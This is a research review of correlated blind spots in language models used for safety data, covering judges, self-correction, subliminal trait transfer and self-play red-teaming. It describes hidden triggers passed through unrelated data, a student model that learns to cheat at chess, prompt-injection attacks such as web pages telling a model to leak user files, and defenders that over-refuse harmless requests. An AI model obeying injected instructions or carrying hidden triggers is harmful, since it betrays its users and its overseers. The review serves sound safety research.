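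If the two models had picked different wrong options on all 12 questions, κ would drop to 0.19, although they would still be failing on the same questions. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it would be 0.50 in both cases. The older measure is the closer match for gaps in safety data, because the covariance is positive when both models fail on 12 questions instead of 4, whichever wrong options they choose.

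Goel and colleagues applied κ to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions and found that similarity rose with accuracy on both. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so copying within a company could not produce the result. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise, which was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. If this also holds for safety, the latest models from rival developers may have more similar weaknesses than their predecessors did. The total number of shared errors could still shrink, because more accurate models make fewer errors. Both this study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old.

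### Family names as a guide

Findings from 2026 differ on how well model family predicts shared errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their correctness on individual questions correlated at 0.67 on average within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical estimate, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than 3 independent voters.

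*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did not detect more similar errors among models from the same family than among models from different families. The researchers asked fifteen small models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, then compared the size and direction of their errors on each question. The errors of two different models correlated at 0.827 on average, or at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases.

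*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checking model from another family did not share fewer errors with the original judge, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The errors of a Gemma model, from Google, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, from Alibaba, were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The checking model helped most when its errors were least like those of the judge it replaced. It improved the result by 10.0 points when the error consistency was 0.34, but by only 3.0 points when it was 0.65. The helpful differences came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was quick to do so. The researchers tested only six arrangements and two judges, and they present this as an observation, not a law.

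Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "family". Different sizes in a product line often have separate pretraining runs, and in the jailbreak experiment a separate run removed most of the extra similarity between closely related models. A shared base model could then predict shared failures much better than a shared name, which would predict little. Comparisons of Qwen with Gemma cannot settle this because they do not hold the data and the training method constant.

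Even supposedly unrelated models often make very similar mistakes. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. A panel of judges that votes on safety labels would face the same problem, whereas pooling prompts from several generators involves no vote.

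### Judges from the generator's family

A judge that shares another model's mistakes may mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using the answers of the most accurate model from each of several developers as the answer key for Helm. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

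Goel and colleagues gave nine judges free-text answers from 39 models to mark as right or wrong. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across all judges, the scores models received correlated with their similarity to the judge (κ) at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because capable judges resemble other capable models, whose answers are more often right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. These correlations cover pairs of judges and models from different families as well as the same family.

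Judges may also favour text written by related models. The evidence is mixed, and a careless comparison can mistake better answers for favouritism, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, subtracts the preferences of human raters and of six unrelated judges, and still finds that most judges favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines judges that handle images as well as text, and finds signs of favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its smaller relative. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds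 no effect in any of three families after adjusting for human scores and outside judges' assessments.

The judges in these experiments did not label harmful requests. A mild preference for familiar prose could let some stereotyped examples through, but that would matter less than a judge missing the same harms as the generator. The experiments with right and wrong answers are better evidence of shared failures, and they suggest that a judge from the generator's family will pass some errors that a judge from another family would catch. Since similar models from other families can also pass the generator's errors, a developer would have to test the judge on harms that people have labelled.

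Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another's labels. In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns a task and labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 percentage points below their small teachers, and gained 7.4 points from training on the teachers' labels. They gained less when they had been more similar to their teachers before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

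To find the source of the improvement, the researchers looked at questions that the teacher got right and the larger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. A student trained on the teacher's labels got 42.2% of these right, so the labels seem to have passed on some knowledge that the student lacked. A teacher with the same gaps would have had less to pass on. The researchers note that the link between similarity and improvement is a correlation, because they could not make a model less similar without also making it worse. The teacher also only labelled existing examples. A generator that writes its own examples determines which questions the student sees, and the experiment did not test whether similarity makes that selection worse.

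### Errors that a model could catch but does not

Some pipelines even have a model check its own work, as when Bai and colleagues asked a model to criticise the answer it had just given. A model may miss its own error because it cannot recognise it, or because it can but fails to do so. To distinguish these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. For a question about 1 + 1, for example, the statement "The answer is 3" appeared either as the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued, or in the user's message.

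Tsui's measure compares how often the model ends up with the right answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − (success when the error is the model's own) / (success when the error is the user's)

A model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, on problems from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. These models could correct many of the errors, but failed to do so when the errors seemed to be their own.

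Tsui planted these errors instead of using ones the models had made, so that the only difference between the two versions was who appeared to have written the statement. In a separate check using mistakes that models had made in mathematics and factual answers, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when the mistakes appeared in a user's message. The test doesn't show whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it there too.

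Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included self-correction reduced it by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also found that models flag a claim more readily when it appears to come from someone else. This effect was smaller for models that were already good at spotting errors, and each setting had only 30 cases.

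A safety pipeline can avoid this problem by sending the generated example to the judge in a new prompt, as many already do. But a new prompt cannot help with a harm that the model does not recognise in any context. If the model's real mistakes in safety data resemble those in Tsui's check, a second copy of the generator would miss most of them. It might do somewhat better, because a judge only has to notice an error, whereas Tsui also required the right answer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so correction rates are a poor guide to how well a model would judge.

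*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compared review in a fresh session with review by a different model. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the run logs. On a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new session and 27.1% when it did so in the session that had produced it. The difference was not statistically significant.

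Two separate Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2%, meaning both reported about half of the errors that either found. Reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. One Claude review and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come more from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer than from its being a different model. Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not check the remaining ones against raw output.

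## Whether training on a model's own data keeps its blind spots

The third premise is that training on everything else does not repair the gaps that related models share, so a target stays weak on whatever the data omit. If training did repair them, the gaps would matter less. The experiments in this section bear on the premise for data that a generator writes once, without checking where the target fails.

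### What a model can learn from its own samples

Suppose a model writes text without special instructions, nobody filters the result, and the model then trains on it. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to a text y. Training on y moves the parameters in the direction that makes y more likely, written ∇ log p(y). The average movement over everything the model might write is

Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

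When a model trains on text it generated, the updates towards different texts cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The first training step changes the model only by chance, because a finite sample contains too many of some texts and too few of others.

A safety pipeline avoids this standstill by adding information when it writes or selects the data. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained on the rewritten answers but left out the request to rewrite them, so the model learned to do unprompted what it could already do when asked. A judge that throws out bad examples also adds information. But if no prompt, principle or judge covers a particular harm, the target model can improve on it only if training on other harms generalizes to it.

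In a control experiment for *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues used a Qwen model that was bad at counting letters. They had it answer 11,000 general instructions, after filtering out everything to do with counting or spelling, and then trained a copy of the model on its answers. The copy was about as bad at counting letters as the original, with 26.6% correct against 27.3%.

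### A close test in language inference

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether synthetic data make a model's blind spots worse, rather than just preserving them. They expected model-written examples to be less varied than human-written ones and to rely more on the generator's shortcuts, which further training would reinforce.

Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often answer "implies" when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut usually works, but "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". Zhang and Pavlick measured general ability with MultiNLI, a large and varied collection of sentence pairs. They measured the blind spot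 with HANS, a set of pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019 to catch models using such shortcuts.

The generator and the task model were both copies of Llama-2-7B. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned the generator on MultiNLI and had it write 1.8 million new examples. They prepared six starting versions of the task model, trained on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 and 391,722 MultiNLI examples. Each version then trained further on one of three kinds of data, in sets of 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 examples:

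- original examples from MultiNLI
- a random sample of the synthetic examples
- synthetic examples chosen so that the word-overlap shortcut always gave the right answer

On MultiNLI, enough synthetic data helped the less-trained models about as much as original data did. The well-trained models gained little from either. On HANS, synthetic data usually helped less than original data or did more harm. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that HANS scores would fall while MultiNLI scores rose, but this happened only in the model that had started with 20,000 examples. The model that had started with all 391,722 also lost a fair amount on HANS, but its scores fluctuated as the synthetic set grew, and Zhang and Pavlick called that result inconclusive.

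As feared, training on the deliberately biased data drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

Their word-overlap counts may explain why ordinary synthetic data did less damage. Overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic "implies" examples, compared with 1.6% of the original ones, but it also became about twice as common under the other two labels. In a set with equal numbers of each label, "implies" would be the right answer for about 91% of the overlapping synthetic pairs and 90% of the overlapping original pairs. The generator copied the shortcut from its training data and barely strengthened it. It also kept writing counterexamples, with 2,194 in the full pool.

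Those counterexamples had a low but nonzero q(x). The biased set brought q(x) to zero, so that set is the closer match for a true blind spot. But it also had extra examples that reward the shortcut, because every "implies" pair in it had overlapping words. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these extra examples from the effect of the missing counterexamples, and a safety corpus with a gap would normally have only the missing counterexamples.

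The result may not apply to safety for other reasons too. The original data contained the same shortcut, so the study compared two flawed sources. The most-trained starting model had also already seen all the original examples. The generator had no safety training, so it never refused to write an example or softened one. Zhang and Pavlick could measure the blind spot because researchers had already found it and built a test for it, whereas a developer may not know which harms are missing. A small loss of average accuracy may be tolerable in language inference but not in safety, where an attacker can look for the weak spot and use it repeatedly.

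Safety blind spots may also be easier to correct than a word-overlap shortcut. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may apply this to harms it never saw in training, but no equally general habit would correct the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick caution that their findings may not extend to other biases, and that a generator's broad knowledge of the world could sometimes make its data less biased than human data.

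### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A generator can also pass on traits that its text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then often named that animal as its favourite.

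Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect. A simple classifier could hardly tell one teacher's number lists from the control lists (0.53, where 0.5 is guessing), so a judge that checks the data for harmful content would probably flag nothing.

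The effect is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. For example, Qwen students of a tiger-loving OLMo teacher named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4% before training.

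In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the different things "the same model" can mean, much as Chang and colleagues did for jailbreaks. They used small Pythia base models that differed in their initial parameters, the order of their training text, or both. For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings on a teacher's numbers, and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column of the table gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal among only the students that passed this threshold.

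| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits did transfer between different models, but the effect was usually weak, and in Pythia the strongest cases often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability. The results were different with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in the main comparison using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. For data written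 once, a generator from another pretraining run therefore gives some protection against inherited traits, but it may give much less if the developer also uses the generator's probabilities.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's own parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions were the same in training and testing, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out of the test. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the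 parameters of a Pythia model, which had 160 million parameters and no chat training. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with chat models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, so both findings may be right for the models concerned.

### Inheriting a trait and inheriting an omission

A model that trains on its own output can keep all of its blind spots, because data that omit a harm do nothing to correct the model's existing weakness on it. This process differs from subliminal learning, in which training pulls a student model towards a trait that its teacher has and it lacks. A model training on its own output has no such trait to acquire.

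The letter-counting experiment shows both processes. In its main part, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and had it answer the same general instructions as in the control. The answers still contained nothing about counting or spelling, yet a student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on them. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%. The student's ability to count letters therefore depended on what the teacher could do as well as on what the text covered.

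In the same way, a generator that handles some harm much better than the target might partly repair a weakness in the target that its examples don't cover, but a generator with the same weakness could not. The process can also make a target worse. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. In another test, they steered a teacher towards cheating at computer chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

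A generator's habit of helping with a certain kind of harmful request might pass to a target in this way, even if no such request appears in the data. The evidence for this is indirect, because in each of these experiments the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait. A weakness that a generator picked up in ordinary training may have a weaker effect on the data.

### Whether safety training fills the gap

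The main objection to the third premise is that safety training generalises. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with burglary and harassment may have learned to refuse harmful requests in general. If so, g(x) could be close to 1, where g(x) is the share of a failure on an omitted harm that training on other harms repairs.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this by narrowing the safety data. They trained copies of a helpful-only Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" copies but only one category, either harassment or illegal acts, for the "narrow" copies. A much larger model wrote the safe answers using Bai and colleagues' critique-and-revision method. The researchers repeated the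 procedure with four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on subordination to humans.

Many requests belong to more than one category, so the narrow data could have included other harms. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore removed the harassment examples that also involved weapons, and the illegal-acts examples that also involved misinformation. Under every constitution, the narrow copies still did significantly better than the helpful-only model, both on a general safety test and on the categories the researchers had filtered out.

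Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that safety examples mostly select one of them. A few hundred refusals to harass people could then bring out a character that refuses other harms as well. How well this worked depended on the constitution, and those that did best with broad data did not always do best with narrow data. A developer who compares constitutions only on harms the data cover might therefore choose one that generalises poorly.

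*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) provides more mixed evidence from a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Its developers removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data, then tested the classifier on them. It did about as well on three of the topics as a version trained on all the data. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, which the developers still considered reasonable for an unseen topic. Copyright may be harder because a request for the full text of a novel resembles an ordinary request for information, whereas a model can classify a request for a bomb recipe as unsafe even without training on bombs. The classifier only has to label prompts, so this result may not predict how a chatbot would respond to them.

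Chang and colleagues' experiment, which replaced one set of safety data with another, also supports the objection. But in *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran more than 5,000 tests on over 120 models and concluded that safe behaviour depends on the category of harm instead of being a general skill. However, they tested finished models and did not control the training data. A model's poor results in one category would count against generalisation only if it had no training examples of that category. It may instead have had too few examples, or its developer may have decided to allow such requests.

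Deniz and colleagues also found a drawback to learning from text that another model wrote in advance. A model trained this way, without a later stage of learning from its own attempts, scored 2.6 on tests with slightly altered inputs, while a model with the same architecture scored 56.9. The tests cover tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so they do not measure refusals. Still, the result is a reminder that a model can learn a teacher's answers without gaining its ability to handle unfamiliar inputs.

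The evidence for generalisation is strongest where the target model already recognises the harm. Mistral 7B's pretraining data presumably covered weapons and misinformation, so the model only had to learn to refuse. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't help with a request that the model fails to recognise as harmful, such as the one for a pleasant timetable that keeps an elderly man away from his daughter. The harms that a whole model family misses are likely to be of this kind, so an experiment that removes weapons or copyright from the data probably overestimates g(x) for them.

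### Rare cases over repeated rounds

Developers train successive models, and each can write training data for the next. Zhang and Pavlick cite a statistical analysis by Seddik and colleagues, which found that repeated training on generated data makes the rare parts of the original distribution disappear.

This can happen even when the generator is unbiased. In a simple example, each new model trains on the previous model's corpus and writes a new one of the same size, with no outside data. The probability that it writes a given harm type equals that type's frequency in its training corpus. A type that occurs k times in the first corpus will occur k times in the second on average, but the actual number will vary. If the number reaches zero, no later model will write that type. For a large corpus, the chances that a type has disappeared are as follows.

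| Examples in the first corpus | Gone after one round | Gone after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
| 100 | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

The chance of losing a type of harm depends on the number of examples of that type, and hardly at all on the total size of the corpus. A list of categories with a quota for each would prevent the loss of any listed harm, and keeping the original human-written examples in every round would prevent the loss of the harms they cover. Real models can also write things that were not in their training data, so a lost type might come back. But a generator that overproduces typical examples would lose rare ones faster than the table shows.

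Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, ran ten such rounds with a small Qwen model that writes code. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Python samples, then trained each new version only on samples written by the previous one. They measured how unlikely each round's output was under the first model, and found that both the average and the spread of this measure grew. This is evidence that the output drifted and accumulated errors, but not that rare cases vanished, because a model that only dropped its rarest samples would have produced more likely output.

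The same researchers reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, covering subjects from software vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Ten involved training a model on text generated by other language models, and none of the ten discussed the risk of amplified bias or declining quality. Another 27 involved no model training, so the issue did not arise. The review counts how many papers were exposed to the risk but does not check whether their results suffered, and the ten papers gave readers no measurements from which to judge.

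## One model as both attacker and defender

The generators described so far write their examples without seeing how the target responds. In self-play, the generator becomes an attacker that sends each prompt to the target, the defender, and earns a reward when the defender fails. Both then train on the outcome. This ties q(x), the chance of obtaining a usable example of x, to f(x), the chance that the target fails on it. The attacker earns the most from prompts the defender fails on most often, so the covariance between omissions and failures should decrease, even if one model plays both roles. But this only works for prompts the attacker can produce and the judge can score correctly.

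### The Self-RedTeam game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a game that uses a single set of parameters for both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role.

1. The attacker receives a seed, a plainly worded request from the WildJailbreak collection. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful. The others resemble harmful requests but are innocent, such as "develop a program that reads public government files".
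2. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful but become harder to refuse, and an innocent one should look suspicious but stay innocent.
3. The defender answers. Each player reasons privately before it writes, and the other never sees that reasoning.
4. WildGuard, the classifier that Chang and colleagues also used, labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, labels the response in the same way, and decides whether the response is a refusal.
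5. Both players receive their rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters.

Half of the seeds skip the second step and reach the defender unchanged, so that it also practises on plain requests.

The defender gains reward for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. If each is worth one point, the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, which is as follows.

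| WildGuard's label for the prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attacker also gets a bonus when WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and is penalized when the labels differ. Without this rule, the attacker could win by turning harmless seeds into harmful prompts, and the defender would get too few prompts that it should answer.

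Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families. On the adversarial prompts in WildGuard's test set, the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.169 to 0.080, compared with 0.122 for a copy trained on a fixed set of prompts with no attacker. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 0.237 to 0.094, but the copy trained without an attacker reached 0.102, so most of that improvement did not depend on self-play. The attacker made more difference to the Llama model on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, where the rate was 0.214 with an attacker and 0.259 without.

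Training against a defender that also learns had a clearer effect on the attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 in their classification. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained, which also faced a fixed target, had collapsed in a similar way. An attacker that keeps winning with one tactic gets no reward for finding another until the defender learns to resist the first.

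Self-play also moved the attacker away from what the original model would have written. The original model's perplexity, which is higher for text the model is less likely to produce, was 24.74 on the self-play attacks and 8.62 on attacks from the attacker with a fixed opponent. This suggests that searching for failures can raise a low p(x), the chance that a generator produces x. But clumsy or strange wording also raises perplexity, so the measure overstates how many of the new prompts reflect new ideas.

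### What the safety theorem covers

Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, it would score −1 on that prompt in the idealised game. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score could be no higher than −1. But a defender that refuses everything scores at least 0, so the defender could do better by switching to that strategy, which means the game was not at equilibrium.

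The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, as the researchers point out, and "safe" means rated safe by the reward model. The proof also assumes an attacker that can choose any prompt, while a trained attacker learns only from the prompts it happens to write. If it almost never writes a certain kind of prompt, training gives little information about how the defender would respond to that kind. Training can then settle with the defender winning nearly every round, even though it would still fail on prompts the attacker has never tried.

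La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the guarantee is too easy to satisfy. They show that an equilibrium can include either a defender that refuses every prompt or an ideal defender that helps with every harmless request and stays safe on every harmful one. Both defenders are safe, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the useful one.

Their result about the refusing defender assumes that the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer scores better than a refusal. Self-RedTeam as implemented does not fit that assumption well. Half of its seeds are harmless, and in the table above the defender earns 2 points for answering a harmless prompt and 0 for refusing it. A defender that refuses everything could therefore score higher by answering those prompts, as long as the attacker keeps them harmless. A milder form of excessive refusal did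 occur in practice. When Liu and colleagues left out the private reasoning, their Llama model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.4% before training.

### Do shared parameters weaken the attacker?

The second objection from La Malfa and colleagues concerns the training itself. Let y_A be the attacker's prompt, y_D the defender's response and r the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is −r. As before, ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes a text y more likely. Reinforcement learning makes each move more likely in proportion to its reward, so the two roles contribute these updates:

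defender: r · ∇ log π(y_D | y_A)

attacker: −r · ∇ log π(y_A)

When one model plays both roles, its parameters move by the sum, averaged over many rounds:

r · [∇ log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇ log π(y_A)]

If the defender resists the attack, r is positive, and the update makes the safe response more likely and the failed attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the harmful response less likely and the attack more likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same parameters. On their account, the model drifts into a compromise in which its attacks and defences fit each other, which they call self-consistency, and it stops searching for the worst prompts.

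The formula moves the attacker away from prompts that the defender already handles, so its signs do not establish that the attacker will settle on them. It would push two separate models in the same directions, and these are the right directions because an attacker should drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work.

When one model plays both roles, a training step that improves the defence also changes the parameters used to write the attacks. The size of this side effect depends on how closely the two roles' updates align, measured by their inner product. If the inner product is close to zero, the roles barely affect each other. This is possible because the model plays them under different instructions, and large models can learn many unrelated tasks in a single set of parameters. Liu and colleagues also scaled the rewards separately for each role, which they considered critical for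 letting one model learn from opposite signals.

The derivation is also incomplete. It defines the attacker's objective as the negative of the defender's, so the two always sum to zero. When both roles share one set of parameters, their full gradients therefore cancel, and any change that helps one role on average hurts the other by the same amount. The formula above holds only if each role's update ignores how the shared parameters affect the other role's move. Training does work that way in practice, but the estimate of how a defender's step affects the attacker then needs another term for the reward the attacker loses because the defence has improved. The step helps the attacker only if the side effect of sharing parameters is larger than that loss.

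The mathematics shows that the attacker and defender roles can interfere when they share parameters, and that using separate parameters removes this source of interference. An experiment is needed to find out whether the interference is strong enough to matter.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the model and training two LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapter adds about 250 million parameters, or 2%. They kept Self-RedTeam's instructions, seed source and judge, and compared the two methods on three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the attack success rate on WildGuard's adversarial prompts, where lower is safer.

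| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.282 | 0.234 | 0.122 |
| 7 billion | 0.279 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.131 |

Separating the attacker and defender roles more than halved the rate for the smallest model, while ordinary self-play reduced it by 17%. At 7 billion parameters the two methods were nearly equal, and at 14 billion self-play did slightly better. Perhaps larger models have enough capacity to learn both roles.

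But the new method both separates the roles and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the smallest model, whose average score on five reasoning tests fell from 0.745 to 0.671 under Self-RedTeam but only to 0.738 with adapters. Training both roles with a single shared adapter would show which change mattered, but the study does not report such a run.

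The 0.122 is also the best of four results that the researchers obtained at that model size, using different adapter sizes and training lengths. The other three ranged from 0.196 to 0.240. One run at 7 billion parameters collapsed, producing a model that answered only 3.2% of the harmless prompts in one test. Self-RedTeam achieved a reduction of only 21% for the 14-billion-parameter model in this comparison, while Liu and colleagues had reported 53% in the original study. The untrained models also scored differently in the two studies, so the test conditions cannot have been identical.

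A direct comparison of the attackers is better evidence for the theory. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests, sent the results to the untrained model of the same size, and used GPT-5.4 to judge which attacks worked. Attackers that had shared parameters with their defender succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for attackers with their own adapter. When each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, the separate attackers again did better, succeeding 17% and 18% of the time, compared with 6% at both sizes for the attackers that had shared parameters.

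Self-consistency may not explain all of this. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, the smallest shared-parameter attacker often commented on how to improve a prompt instead of writing one. Damage from full fine-tuning could have caused this failure. The attacks from both methods were also similar in meaning and about equally varied in meaning, differing mainly in length and wording. The separate attackers had found more effective ways to make much the same requests. The similarity is expected, since both methods start from the same kind of seed.

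*MAGIC* (2026) separates the roles further by training all the parameters of an attacker and a defender. Its tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show why attack success rates should be reported alongside how often the model answers harmless prompts. Training only the defender reduced the attack success rate on WildGuard's adversarial prompts to 0.000, while the main version of the game reduced it to 0.015. But the defender trained alone answered only 68.0% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 95.6% for the one trained in the game. This suggests that training against an attacker mainly helped the defender learn which suspicious prompts it could safely answer.

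In all of these designs, the attacker and defender have the same origin. Two adapters on one frozen base come from the same pretraining run, like the pairs with nearly identical jailbreak profiles in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Separating the roles can stop them from interfering with each other, but both start without any idea that the base model lacks.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published experiment of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. All the results are OpenAI's own figures, many from internal tests.

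GPT-Red mainly carries out prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. For example, a web page that a model reads for a user might contain instructions to send the user's files elsewhere. In each training round, the researchers' software picks an ordinary task for the defender, one place that the attacker may edit (such as a single search result), and a goal for the attack, such as leaking private data. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on what happens before submitting a final version. It gets no reward if that version breaks the rules about what it may edit.

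The attacker started from the parameters of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5 itself. The attacker and defenders therefore belong to one family, at least in that they share a developer. They did not share parameters during training, so the objection about colliding updates does not apply.

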